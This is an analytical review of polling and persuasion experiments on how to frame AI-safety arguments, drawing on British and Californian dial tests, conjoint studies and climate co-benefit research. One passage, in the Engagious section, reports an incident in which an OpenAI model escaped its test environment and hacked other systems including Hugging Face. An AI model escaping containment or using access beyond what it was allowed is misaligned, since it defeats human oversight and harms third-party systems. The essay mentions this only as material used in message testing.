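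Conservative voters gave the Innovation and Growth message 71.5 and Labour voters gave it 69.1. It was the only message that Conservative voters rated higher than Labour voters did. Green voters gave it 59.3, which the report describes as active dislike even though it is above the midpoint. Men gave it 69.3 and women 65.0, the widest gender gap for any message.

These results are more favorable to the precondition frame than its last place suggests. The Market Optimists, the British group most likely to fear that safety rules will deprive them of AI's benefits, preferred this message to the runner-up, copyright, by 5 points. But the study did not measure whether the message made them more supportive of rules, and they may simply have liked hearing about growth and less red tape.

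Among everyone else, talking about danger worked at least as well. The long-term message beat Innovation and Growth by 3.3 points overall. It led by 16 points among the Alarmed Populists and by smaller margins in three other groups, while the two messages did about equally well among the Hopeful Regulators. The long-term message is almost entirely about risk, but it ends with a very short version of the catastrophe argument, in which the speaker says that if we get AI right, we benefit, and if we get it wrong, we may not get another chance.

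### What the slider measured

The long-term message had the lowest scores while people listened, and Diffusion calls it an argument that people do not engage with. Diffusion interprets low scores for the workers message differently. When the speaker described corporations replacing British workers, the slider fell below 50 among the Disengaged Traditionalists and the Uncertain Middle. Diffusion says these listeners were objecting to the prospect of losing jobs, and that the passage was "working as intended."

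That interpretation is sensible, but it should apply to biological weapons too. If people move the slider down when they hear about something bad, a message about danger will score low while it plays, however convincing it is, and a message about faster health care will score high. When people later judge the whole argument, the first message will seem to gain support and the second to lose it. Some of the difference between the two sets of scores may therefore come from how people used the slider rather than from a change of mind.

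The ratings given afterward avoid most of this problem, so they are the better guide. Their weakness is that each person heard all five messages. Someone who has just heard a speaker call the tech firms' conduct "robbery" may find a speech about risk-based rules bland. Random order spreads this effect evenly over the messages but doesn't remove it. In ordinary life, people often hear one such argument on its own.

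### Does a message need someone to blame?

Diffusion says that the strongest predictor of success is whether a message names specific actors, identifies concrete harms and offers a clear remedy. Innovation and Growth names no culprit or concrete harm, and its remedy is vague. This explanation is plausible, but five messages are far too few to establish it. The messages also differed in topic, in the strength of the proposed policy and in how much they said about benefits.

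The evidence is strongest for the idea that a clear remedy helps. Between 30 and 42 seconds into the regulator message, the speaker described the powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems. The score rose by 11 to 18 points in every group, and the gap between the groups narrowed from 8.1 points to 2.7. The evidence that blame helps is mixed. The score rose faster than at any other point in any message, by 11.6 points in eight seconds, when the speaker in the copyright message used the word "robbery." But the workers message, which has a clear villain, finished only 1.8 points ahead of the long-term message, which has none.

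At least two other things could explain the weak score for Innovation and Growth. In the same survey, 85 percent of people wanted stronger laws on AI, as did around 95 percent of the Alarmed Populists and Pragmatic Sceptics. People who wanted stronger laws had good reason to give a low score to a speaker who promised less red tape, whatever they thought of the link between safety and benefits. The survey also found that 68 percent expected AI mainly to benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. These people could have believed that AI would bring growth without expecting to share in it.

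Doubt about the promised benefits is a less likely reason that some people cooled toward the message. Respondents expected AI to do more good than harm in only five of the 18 areas the survey covered, but these included health care, productivity at work, economic growth and the efficiency of government services, so the speaker had chosen the benefits that British people find easiest to believe. The report quotes no focus-group participant on this message, so its own explanation is a guess.

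Its advice to campaigners is also hard to follow. It recommends starting with a positive vision of the future, because the most persuasive messages "are not catalogues of harms." Elsewhere it advises naming the antagonist before the harm, and it tells politicians to avoid messages heavy on innovation and growth. The first and last recommendations are compatible, since the copyright message opens with the culture people love and the artists who make it, which is a positive vision but not a promise about AI. But all the messages except the long-term one opened with something pleasant, so a positive opening cannot explain why some of them did better than others.

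One part of the British study did assign different wordings at random. A third of respondents rated how important it was for the government to create strong laws to regulate AI. For another third, the question ended with "rather than relying on technology from the United States," and for the rest it ended with "before China does." The US ending raised the net share who considered this important by 10 points, while the China ending raised it by 2, which could be due to chance. Among the Market Optimists, the China ending lowered it by 18 points, though only about 150 of them saw each version. The result for the US ending is hard to interpret because that wording makes the question partly about dependence on another country.

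### Dial tests in the United States

An earlier study, Diffusion's *California AI Compass*, used the same method to test five messages on 1,400 Californian adults between April 29 and May 8, 2025. The most successful was "Fair Costs, Shared Gains," in which the speaker began with rising prices, blamed corporations for using AI and personal data to push them up, and asked for a law to guarantee fair pricing. It came first both during and after the recording in every group except the Market Optimists, who preferred "Trust Innovators," a message in favor of the industry's position.

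The industry message did fairly well with other groups. The Hopeful Regulators, who strongly favor regulation, rated it 75 on average for how convincing it was, and the Alarmed Populists rated it 72. Many people who want rules evidently also find arguments for innovation convincing, as the Fulcrum's American survey found in 2024. If advocates of safety measures ignore innovation, only their opponents will make that argument.

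The Californian report presents safety as the condition for AI's benefits: "If we fix the fears, we free the gains." It argues that clear rules would give banks, hospitals and schools public permission to use AI. As evidence, it cites a rise in net support of 8 points for privacy rules and 9 points for civil rights protections after people heard the messages. But no comparison group answered the questions twice without hearing the messages, so the messages may not have caused the rise. More importantly, people can support privacy rules without accepting the use of AI. Testing the claim would have required asking people whether they would accept AI in their hospital or bank once the rules were in place.

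In California, offers to "retrain workers for the AI future" tended to backfire, especially with Latino voters, because people took them to confirm that they would lose their jobs. Messages about making companies pay for automating did better. A message about jobs that presents safety as the condition for AI's benefits could backfire in the same way if it reminds listeners of job losses they hadn't been thinking about.

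The most recent American tests come from the research firm Engagious, which held dial sessions with liberal men, liberal women, conservative men and conservative women in July and August 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a case for safety rules that worked with all four groups and included nothing about AI's benefits. It starts with problems people already see, such as threats to jobs, harm to children, loss of privacy and the spread of data centers. It then describes a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After that it turns to possible catastrophes, and it ends with specific rules, such as government testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

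The Hugging Face incident was new in the second round. The first script had relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing but conservatives did not. When the incident replaced the warnings, dangers that had sounded like scaremongering became believable. Engagious calls the persuasive effect "sizable," but it doesn't publish scores or the number of participants. Between rounds, the firm also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, and added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes, or a different mix of people, could have contributed.

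In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If people will back a kill switch without being persuaded of the worst dangers, they may not need to be persuaded of the benefits, as the precondition frame tries to do. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific rules than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. The British Innovation and Growth message described its rules only as clear and risk-based, which is the kind of general language these conservatives resisted.

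Participants also heard a "techno-optimistic" script that argued the other side. They did not believe many of its claims about rapidly improving health, longer lives, food production and the economy. They also did not accept that AI would solve the energy problem it creates, or that it would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Their doubts are a problem for any precondition message that relies on spectacular benefits. The warm response to the opening of the British message suggests that shorter waits for a doctor are a safer promise.

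### When the purpose of a rule is safety or innovation

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes a conjoint experiment that the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg ran in December 2025. They asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal had three features that varied at random: its purpose (safety or innovation), the authority in charge (government or technology companies), and the level of the rules (national or international).

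Purpose mattered most. Making safety the aim of a proposal raised its chance of being picked by 12 percentage points over making innovation the aim, which is about four times the effect of either of the other features. In other words, people picked about 56 percent of the safety proposals they saw and 44 percent of the innovation proposals. This understates the preference, because both proposals in a pair sometimes had the same purpose. If the researchers drew each proposal's features independently, that happened in half the pairs, where safety and innovation could not compete. An overall rate of 56 percent then implies that safety won about 62 percent of the direct contests, since

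½ × 50% + ½ × 62% = 56%.

A lead of 62 to 38 is large, but much narrower than in most polls, such as the 78 to 10 majority for independent oversight in the British study. One reason may be that the experiment included countries where people value innovation more. Another may be that respondents were also weighing who would enforce the rules. Poll questions also tend to include vivid reasons for choosing safety, while "safety" in the experiment was only one line in a proposal.

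Respondents did not reject regulation aimed at innovation. When they rated each proposal separately on a scale from 1 to 7, even the less popular options averaged above the midpoint. Presenting a rule as good for innovation is therefore unlikely to make it unpopular, but these results suggest that presenting it as good for safety would win more support.

This advice applies best in Britain, Germany and the United States, where the preference for safety was strongest. The preference was somewhat weaker in Brazil and South Africa and modest in India. Respondents in China also leaned toward safety, but the result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 percent of the time). Yet support for regulating AI was as high in China as in Britain and the United States, and higher than in the other four countries. Chinese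 respondents seem to want regulation without wanting it to put safety ahead of innovation. The precondition frame might suit them well, though they were not asked about it here.

People who thought AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety, while left-wing and right-wing respondents made much the same choices. An argument about innovation may therefore work better with people who are relaxed about AI than with conservatives in general. The British results fit this, since the Market Optimists liked Innovation and Growth more than Conservative voters did.

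The experiment tests a trade-off frame, because a proposal could aim at safety or at innovation but not at innovation through safety. Before each set of choices, every respondent read a paired message, a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks. Respondents favored safety after reading it, but the experiment can't show what effect advocates have when they mention benefits, because no group made the same choices without reading about them.

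### Which kinds of message have these tests covered?

The messages fit the five kinds only roughly, because campaigners write speeches to win support and not to keep the kinds apart.

| Test | Benefits mentioned | Dangers mentioned | Closest kind of message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, UK: Innovation and Growth | Health care, public services, growth | "Serious threats," not named | Precondition (trust), mixed with promises of growth and less red tape |
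| UK: long-term | One phrase at the end | Bioweapons, terrorism, loss of control | Risk-only, with a precondition ending (catastrophe) |
| UK: workers | Gains for schools, health care and communities | Lost jobs, profits sent abroad | Precondition, but for sharing the benefits |
| UK: regulator | None | Faulty AI in essential services | Risk-only |
| UK: copyright | A thriving creative culture | Unpaid use of artists' work | Mostly risk-only |
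| Diffusion, California: Fair Costs, Shared Gains | Fair prices | AI used to raise prices | Mostly risk-only |
| Engagious: safety script | None | Present harms, a real incident, catastrophe | Risk-only |
| Engagious: techno-optimist script | Health, long life, food, the economy | None | Benefit-only |
| *Governing Artificial Intelligence* | Innovation as a rule's purpose | Safety as the rival purpose | Trade-off |

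None of these tests isolates the effect of presenting safety as a precondition for AI's benefits. The Innovation and Growth speech comes closest, but no respondent heard a paired version for comparison. Its low score is evidence against that speech but only weak evidence against the argument, and its success with the Market Optimists does not show that the argument was the cause.

A version of the frame closer to the workers message might do better. Its speaker said that giving workers and unions a say would make automation strengthen schools, health care and communities, so that ordinary people got a share. The speaker did not claim that AI's benefits would fail to arrive without safeguards. This message scored 5 points higher than Innovation and Growth, and it addresses most British people's doubt that the gains will reach them. But the two messages differ in too many other ways for the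 comparison to prove much, and the Market Optimists liked the workers message least of the five.

Focus groups that Diffusion held in April 2026 gave similar results. Most of the 48 participants talked about AI with suspicion. They were hopeful mainly when they imagined it filling gaps in failing public services, and only if the commercial terms served the public. One, who runs a children's mental health service in Scotland, described a pilot project that could cut the wait for a suicidal teenager's first appointment from 18 weeks to 12. *UK Compass* reports that these participants turned against AI once the public-interest condition was gone. They were making their own precondition argument, in which the benefit was modest and the condition was about who profits. The survey had ended four months earlier, so it could not test a message based on what they said.

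## Does mentioning AI's benefits weaken concern about its risks?

An advocate who wants people to take AI's dangers seriously may hesitate to praise AI in the same message, because listeners who have just heard about faster cancer diagnosis might worry less about engineered viruses. The British test of the Innovation and Growth message doesn't show whether this happens, because Diffusion did not measure whether the message left people less worried about AI.

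Concern can mean worry about a danger, support for rules to reduce it, or willingness to act, such as by signing a petition. People can have one of these without the others. Engagious, for example, found support for safety policies even among participants who did not worry about catastrophe.

Two known psychological effects, the affect heuristic and the dilution effect, could make a technology's dangers seem smaller when its benefits are mentioned. But research on persuasion suggests that mentioning opposing arguments can strengthen a message if the speaker answers them. Most of this work predates the debate about AI, and the few experiments on AI have mainly put benefits and dangers in separate messages.

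### Why a useful technology seems safer

People tend to think that the more beneficial a technology is, the less risky it is. They consider antibiotics and X-rays very beneficial and not very risky, and food additives risky and not very beneficial. But a very useful machine can also be very dangerous. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people base both judgments on an overall good or bad feeling about the technology. This mental shortcut is called the affect heuristic, after the psychologists' word for such a feeling. If people use it, a text about a technology's benefits should lower their estimate of its risks even if the text contains no information about risks.

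To test this, the researchers asked 219 students in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. The students then read a short text about each technology and rated the technologies again. Some students read that the benefits were high, and others that the benefits were low, the risks were high or the risks were low. The high-benefit text on nuclear power described an almost unlimited supply of electricity that did not depend on imported oil, and did not mention safety. On average, students who read the high-benefit texts rated the risks of all three technologies lower than they had before.

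This tendency has many exceptions. Across all four kinds of text, the rating a text was meant to change moved in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the other rating moved the opposite way in 45 percent of cases, as the theory predicts, but it moved the same way in 23 percent and did not change in the rest.

The effect held up in a much larger replication, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022), which gave the same texts to 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading that benefits were high lowered judged risk by 0.62 points out of 10. Neither study had a group that rated the technologies twice without reading anything, so some of that drop could come from answering the question again. In the closest comparison group, people who read that the benefits were low, risk ratings fell by 0.14 points, about half a point less.

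Reading that the risks were high had a larger effect, lowering judged benefits by 1.01 points. If the same pattern holds for AI, warnings lower people's estimates of its benefits more than praise lowers their estimates of its risks. Mentioning both benefits and risks may therefore reduce concern less than the affect heuristic alone would suggest, though neither study tested a text that included both.

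It is also unclear whether feelings cause the effect. Efendic and colleagues note that neither their study nor the original showed this directly, and that people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good." Someone who reads "How risky is it?" as "How bad is it overall?" will give a lower number after learning about a benefit, even if they are just as afraid of an accident.

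One of the original texts, the low-risk text on nuclear power, resembles an argument for safety measures. It said that risks had been low partly because the federal government heavily monitored and regulated the industry and kept its own regulators at every plant. After reading it, students lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risks from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02. Telling people that regulation works seems to make a technology more attractive, which Elizabeth Kelly's trust argument depends on, but it also made these students less worried about the risks.

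The effect of an argument for new AI rules therefore depends heavily on whether the audience thinks the safeguards already exist. "Independent testing is how we get those medicines" could sound like a demand for a law or like a description of what companies already do. Listeners who hear it as a description have less reason to worry or to want a law. The nuclear text described existing regulation, so the experiment did not test how people respond to a safeguard that is still missing.

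### How extra information dilutes a warning

In 1981 the psychologists Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Robert Lemley showed that irrelevant details can weaken a judgment, a finding now called the dilution effect. People in their experiments made confident predictions about a student's grades when they knew only how many hours the student worked, but became more cautious when they also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept.

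Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated the test with 160 undergraduates. Those who read only that a student named Robert worked either 3 or 31 hours a week predicted grade averages that differed from the norm of 3.0 by a mean of 0.575 points. The difference was only 0.315 points when the description included details that separate groups of students had already judged useless for predicting grades, such as that Robert was cheerful and played tennis a few times a month.

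The effect was stronger among participants who expected to explain their answers in an interview. For them, the useless details cut the distance from 0.62 to 0.11. These participants thought harder, and some read meaning into the useless details. One took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial and so had poor grades. Each average came from only 20 people, but a second task, about whether a patient was likely to be a child abuser, had similar results. Dilution may also affect careful listeners, such as a legislator's staff.

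The most common explanation is that people average the information they receive when they should be adding it up or ignoring some of it. Suppose that a listener gives each part of a message a score for alarm, *s*, and a weight, *w*. The overall level of alarm after a warning and a benefit is then

(*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂).

If the warning about biological weapons scores 9 for alarm and the promise of new medicines scores 1, equal weights give an average of 5. If the listener gives the warning four times as much weight, the average is 7.4. In this model, adding anything less alarming than the warning reduces alarm, but a speaker can limit the reduction by making the warning more prominent.

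Drug advertisements provide better evidence for both predictions. American rules make advertisers list minor side effects as well as serious ones. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements*, played 804 people an audio commercial for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard the full 78-second version, and the others heard a 75-second version that left out three minor side effects. People who heard the full version judged the side effects less severe, although they remembered more of the serious ones.

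The researchers pooled their comparisons and estimated the effect at 0.285 standard deviations, which is fairly small but consistent across several drugs and formats. The effect disappeared when they printed the serious side effects in large, bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black.

These experiments added small dangers to large ones and left the description of the drug's benefits unchanged, so their results also matter for messages that mention only risks. A campaigner who lists AI's wrong restaurant recommendations alongside engineered epidemics may weaken concern even without mentioning any benefits. It is an open question whether mentioning a benefit of AI, such as new medicines, weakens a warning in the same way as mentioning a minor side effect, such as dry mouth.

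There is some reason to doubt that mentioning AI's benefits weakens concern about its risks. Peters and Rothbart argue in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that useless details matter because they change how well a person fits a category. A student who works 31 hours a week and plays tennis seems less like a typical bookworm. Details that fit the stereotype can eliminate the dilution effect or reverse it. By the same reasoning, a benefit that makes AI look like a household appliance could reduce worry, while one that makes AI look extremely powerful could increase it. When Dario Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within a decade, he promises a benefit but also describes a technology powerful enough to be dangerous.

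Some benefits of AI are direct evidence of a danger. A model that can design a new protein to treat a disease has some of the capabilities needed to design a harmful one. A listener who understands this has good reason to worry more after hearing about the treatment.

How the speaker connects the benefit and the danger may also matter. According to *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, useless information weakens judgments partly because people normally assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant. Listeners who hear a paired message about AI have to work out why the speaker mentioned medicines, and may conclude that the medicines are meant to balance the danger. A precondition message gives a different reason, that people could lose the medicines without safety measures. This could make it less prone to dilution than a paired message, but nobody has compared the two.

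### Naming the other side and answering it

Advocates who mention AI's benefits often do so to seem fair, and persuasion researchers have studied whether that works. They call a message two-sided if it includes arguments or facts that favor the other side. In 1999 the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe pooled more than 100 comparisons between one-sided and two-sided messages. Two-sided messages that answered the opposing arguments were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Outside advertising, two-sided messages that left the opposing arguments unanswered were less persuasive than one-sided messages. The average differences were small.

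Advertising was an exception. Advertisements that admitted a drawback without answering it were more credible than ordinary ones, but no more or less persuasive. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of advertising research also found that two-sided messages made the source more credible. People expect advertisers to hide drawbacks, so admitting one may earn a company more trust than it would earn a campaign group.

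AI's benefits are an argument against safety measures only if the measures would delay or prevent them. A paired message reminds people of the benefits but doesn't answer this objection. A precondition message answers it by claiming that the measures are needed to get the benefits. O'Keefe's results therefore favor the precondition message, as long as listeners find its answer believable. Otherwise, the speaker has raised a doubt without removing it.

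The closest evidence on AI comes from an informal series of polls by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term consequences of AI. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds with about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of 11 arguments and gave a new estimate.

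In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Afterward, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. If raising and lowering were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 80 tries. The second and fourth rounds omitted the counterarguments, and estimates rose overall. In the main round, with 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate and 15 percent lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

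This fits O'Keefe's finding that unanswered objections can backfire, but it is weak evidence. The first round was tiny, and participants were not randomly assigned to see the counterarguments, which appeared in some rounds and not in others. Many of the changes also seem to have been noise. Participants rated AI Impacts' control text, which argued only that AI might contribute substantially to making music, the third most compelling of the 11 arguments for danger. The counterarguments also disputed that AI was dangerous, whereas a sentence about new medicines does not.

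A reader of the results suggested adding a response to each counterargument. That would have tested the part of O'Keefe's research that matters most to advocates of the precondition frame, because they have a response.

### Benefits and dangers in separate messages

Three sets of experiments have randomly assigned people to read about AI's benefits, its dangers, or neither. None included a message that combined benefits and dangers.

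Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen published the most direct test in the journal *Science Communication* in 2025. In May 2024 they showed Americans one of two versions of a mock news article of about 400 words. One version, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All," presented AI as a source of more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and personalized education. The other covered the same topics but described errors, surveillance and students who never learn to write. A control group read only a short definition of AI. About 3,000 people remained in the analysis.

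The benefit article made people 0.40 points more positive, on a scale from 1 to 7, about AI's future effects on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. The risk article had twice the effect in the other direction (0.80 points). The benefit article also moved opinion on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks by 0.24 points toward the benefits, while the risk article moved it by 0.67 points toward the risks.

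However, the benefit article did not significantly reduce support for federal regulation, although the researchers had predicted that it would. It also did not significantly change agreement with the statement that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. The risk article raised support for regulation by 0.21 points and agreement with this statement by 0.31. Americans who read only about AI's benefits became more hopeful about it but not clearly less willing to regulate it.

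The study does not show whether people who read the article also became less worried. Someone who becomes more hopeful about medicine but stays just as afraid of surveillance will still move toward "the benefits outweigh the risks." In addition, the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but the control group had no article to read, so the groups may have differed in patience too.

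Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, studied one environmental benefit of AI and one environmental danger. They divided 2,142 Americans into a control group, two groups that read a positive text about AI's effect on the environment, and two that read a negative one. The positive text said that AI could help buildings use less energy. The negative text said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Each text cited either a scientist or a news article, but the choice of source made almost no difference to the results.

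People rated AI's likely effect on the environment from -100 to 100, and the control group averaged 8.5. As the researchers intended, positive texts raised this average by 20.5 points and negative texts lowered it by 29.4. The texts changed support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies much less. On a scale of the same length, negative texts raised support by 5.4 points and positive texts lowered it by 4.2.

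The paper's abstract states that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but that result misses the usual 5 percent threshold (*p* = 0.069). The test was also one-sided, so it counted only changes in the direction the researchers had predicted. That is legitimate because they registered their predictions in advance, but a two-sided test would double the *p* values to about 0.14 for the positive texts and 0.054 for the negative ones. The gap of almost 10 points between the two groups of readers is much harder to attribute to chance. What people read about AI and energy did affect their support for regulation, but the study doesn't establish with confidence how much of the gap came from the positive texts.

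The texts were about the environment, but the survey also asked how AI would affect humanity in general. The negative text lowered this rating by 10.5 points. The positive text raised it by only 1.8 points, with a margin of error from about 4 points worse to 8 points better. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the effects differed because the positive text was about technology for buildings, while the negative text was about AI in general.

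The positive text also resembled a precondition message because it presented most of the benefit as dependent on government policy. It said that AI alone could reduce energy use in buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, but that energy efficiency policies and low-carbon power could increase the reduction to 40 percent and cut carbon emissions by up to 90 percent. Readers' support for regulating AI companies did not rise, but the policies in the text were about energy and would not have restricted those companies. A message may have to name the rule it is meant to build support for, since people who learn that AI's benefits depend on one policy have no particular reason to support another.

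### Does one worry drive out another?

Critics of warnings about human extinction from AI say these warnings distract people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and false information. If people's capacity for worry were fixed, mentioning AI's benefits might also draw their attention away from its dangers.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' argument in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

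Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated how serious immediate harms would be if they happened 0.42 points lower out of 10. But that result was borderline once the researchers allowed for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophes.

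Worrying about one danger of AI therefore doesn't seem to reduce worry about another. Reading about a benefit could have a different effect, because it can change how people feel about AI as a whole. The ratings from the group that saw only benefits could show whether this happens. Hoes and Gilardi chart those ratings, but the text of their article gives estimated effects only for the headlines about catastrophe. Their data are in a public archive, Harvard Dataverse, so other researchers can calculate the missing estimates without a new survey.

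### Worry, support for rules and willingness to act

The studies measured different parts of concern, and most of them measured only one or two.

| Study | What people read | Worry | Support for rules | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finucane and colleagues, repeated by Efendic and colleagues | Benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives | Judged risk fell (by 0.62 points out of 10 in the replication) | Not measured | Not measured |
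| AI Impacts | Arguments that AI is dangerous, with counterarguments | Estimated risk mostly fell | Not measured | Not measured |
| Palm and colleagues | Benefits of AI | Not measured separately from hope | No significant change | Not measured |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI's benefits for the environment | No clear change in AI's expected effect on humanity | Fell by 4.2 points on a 200-point scale (*p* = 0.069) | More interest in paying for a chatbot |
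| Hoes and Gilardi | Benefits of AI | Measured, but no effect given in the article's text | Measured in the second experiment, but no effect given | Petition, but no effect given |

The clearest evidence that mentioning benefits reduces worry comes from studies of older technologies, while the evidence on support for regulation comes from studies of AI. Together they suggest that a message mentioning only benefits makes people somewhat less worried but has little effect on their support for regulation. The studies also used different participants and texts, so they can't show that the same person would become less worried and still support regulation about as much.

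Hearing about AI's benefits can reasonably lower support for rules without lowering worry about risks. AI's ability to find medicines does not make it less likely that somebody will use AI to make a biological weapon, so worrying less about the weapon would be a mistake. But someone who learns that AI could find medicines, and thinks a rule would delay them, has a reason to support the rule less. The precondition frame tries to change the belief that rules delay benefits, so it could protect support for rules even if it did nothing to protect worry.

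If the effects of good and bad news simply add up, we can roughly forecast the effect of a paired message. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, a rise of 5.4 points and a fall of 4.2 would nearly cancel out, leaving a rise of 1.2 on a 200-point scale. In the study by Palm and colleagues, a paired message would keep the full 0.21-point increase in support for regulation, if the benefit article really had no effect on that support. An advocate who likes to mention benefits would find the first forecast discouraging and the second reassuring.

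Both forecasts could be wrong, because the effects of mentioning benefits and risks may not simply add together. Mentioning a benefit could weaken the warning if listeners average what they hear, or strengthen it if they trust a balanced speaker more. Palm and colleagues noted in 2025 that few studies had shown people positive and negative arguments about AI together. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment later that year could not test the effect of combining them, because all participants read the same balanced text.

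Researchers know least about willingness to act, and their measures of it mostly cover consumer behavior. In the survey by Brodeur and colleagues, negative texts reduced people's plans to use chatbots by 9.3 points on a 200-point scale, while positive texts left those plans unchanged. Positive texts did increase interest in buying a chatbot subscription, by 8.0 points, although they described only energy use in buildings. A safety advocate who praises AI may therefore also increase demand for it, which matters mainly to those who want the industry to slow down rather than those who want safer products.

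Getting people to act politically is harder than changing their survey answers. Most American voters already support AI safety rules but give the issue a low priority. If people call a legislator or change their vote because they are worried, a message that calms them could hurt a campaign even if their support stays high. Hoes and Gilardi came closest to testing this when they asked participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development. But signing a petition during a paid survey takes very little effort, and a campaign would need to know who writes to legislators, donates or votes differently weeks later.

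## What happened when climate policy was presented through its benefits?

Climate campaigners faced a similar problem years before AI safety advocates did. Many people did not accept that human activity was warming the planet, and warnings about the danger left them unmoved. Researchers therefore began to test messages about "co-benefits," the good things a climate policy brings besides a more stable climate. Someone who thinks climate change is a hoax can still want the cleaner air that comes from replacing a coal plant with wind turbines, or the work for builders that comes from insulating houses.

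The precondition frame ("test AI models and get new medicines") resembles climate messages such as "cut emissions and get cleaner air." Both promote a protective policy by pointing to something people will gain from it. The climate experiments are much larger and more numerous than the tests of AI messages, and they suggest that this approach is less effective than its early supporters hoped.

### Believing in a benefit and reading about one

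Bain, Hornsey and colleagues studied 155 deniers for *Promoting pro-environmental action in climate change deniers* (2012). Those who thought climate action would make people more caring, or advance the economy and technology, intended to do more for the environment. The researchers then ran an experiment with 347 people, in which deniers who read about these benefits reported stronger intentions to act than deniers who read about avoiding the risks of climate change.

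In *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*, Bain, Milfont and colleagues (2015) surveyed 6,196 people, mostly students, in 24 countries. Participants imagined their country in 2050 after people had acted on climate change. They rated whether the economy, science, crime and disease would be better or worse than today, and whether people would be kinder and more capable. They also reported how likely they were to take political and household actions, and how much of a possible $150 prize they would give to an environmental group.

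People who expected climate action to bring economic and scientific progress, or a more caring society, were more willing to act. These expectations correlated with willingness to act about as strongly as the belief that climate change is important. The correlations were similar among the 908 participants who doubted that humans were changing the climate. Expecting less pollution and disease, which campaigners often cite as benefits, had the weakest correlation with willingness to act.

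The survey recorded what people already believed, so it can't show that telling them about a benefit would make them act. People who like climate policy for other reasons probably also expect it to turn out well. Participants who accepted human-caused climate change were asked to imagine that action had prevented it, so some of the progress they expected may have been the avoided damage itself, which is not a co-benefit.

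*Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reports two experiments with a total of 1,664 Americans. Participants were randomly assigned to read a case for climate policy based on reducing climate risks, economic benefits, building communities or health. The choice of argument did not reliably change support for policy, intentions to change personal behavior or willingness to take political action. Parts of the experiments closely followed the 2012 experiment but did not reproduce its result. Among people who did not think climate change was serious, some of the estimated effects on policy support were negative, but they were too uncertain to draw conclusions from.

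This result shows that arguments about benefits persuaded people no better than arguments about danger, but both could still have persuaded them a little. The experiments could also have missed small differences. Even with all the participants pooled and divided into four equal groups, a difference would have had to be at least about 0.19 standard deviations for the experiments to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Bernauer and McGrath advised policymakers to keep climate risk as the main argument, because changing it would use limited money and public attention for an uncertain gain.

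### A test with 31,324 people

A much larger experiment compared a co-benefits message with no climate message. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*, randomly assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 short online exercises or to a video about tying knots. With about 1,740 people in each group, the experiment could detect effects roughly half the size of the smallest that Bernauer and McGrath's could detect.

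The co-benefits group read a Twitter feed about jobs, economic growth, affordable energy and cleaner air, then described a benefit of climate action that they had experienced or could easily imagine. They did no better than a comparison group that had learned about knots on the three main measures: raising public awareness, political action, and donating or moving money.

The results for single actions were mixed. Goldwert and Vlasceanu report in the supplement to *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions* that the co-benefits exercise raised the odds of sharing a climate video by about 32 percent and the average donation by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. But it lowered people's commitment to eating less red meat by 4 points out of 100. It made no clear difference to signing a petition, writing to a representative or supporting a pro-climate candidate. With a dozen outcomes, one or two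 of these differences could easily be due to chance.

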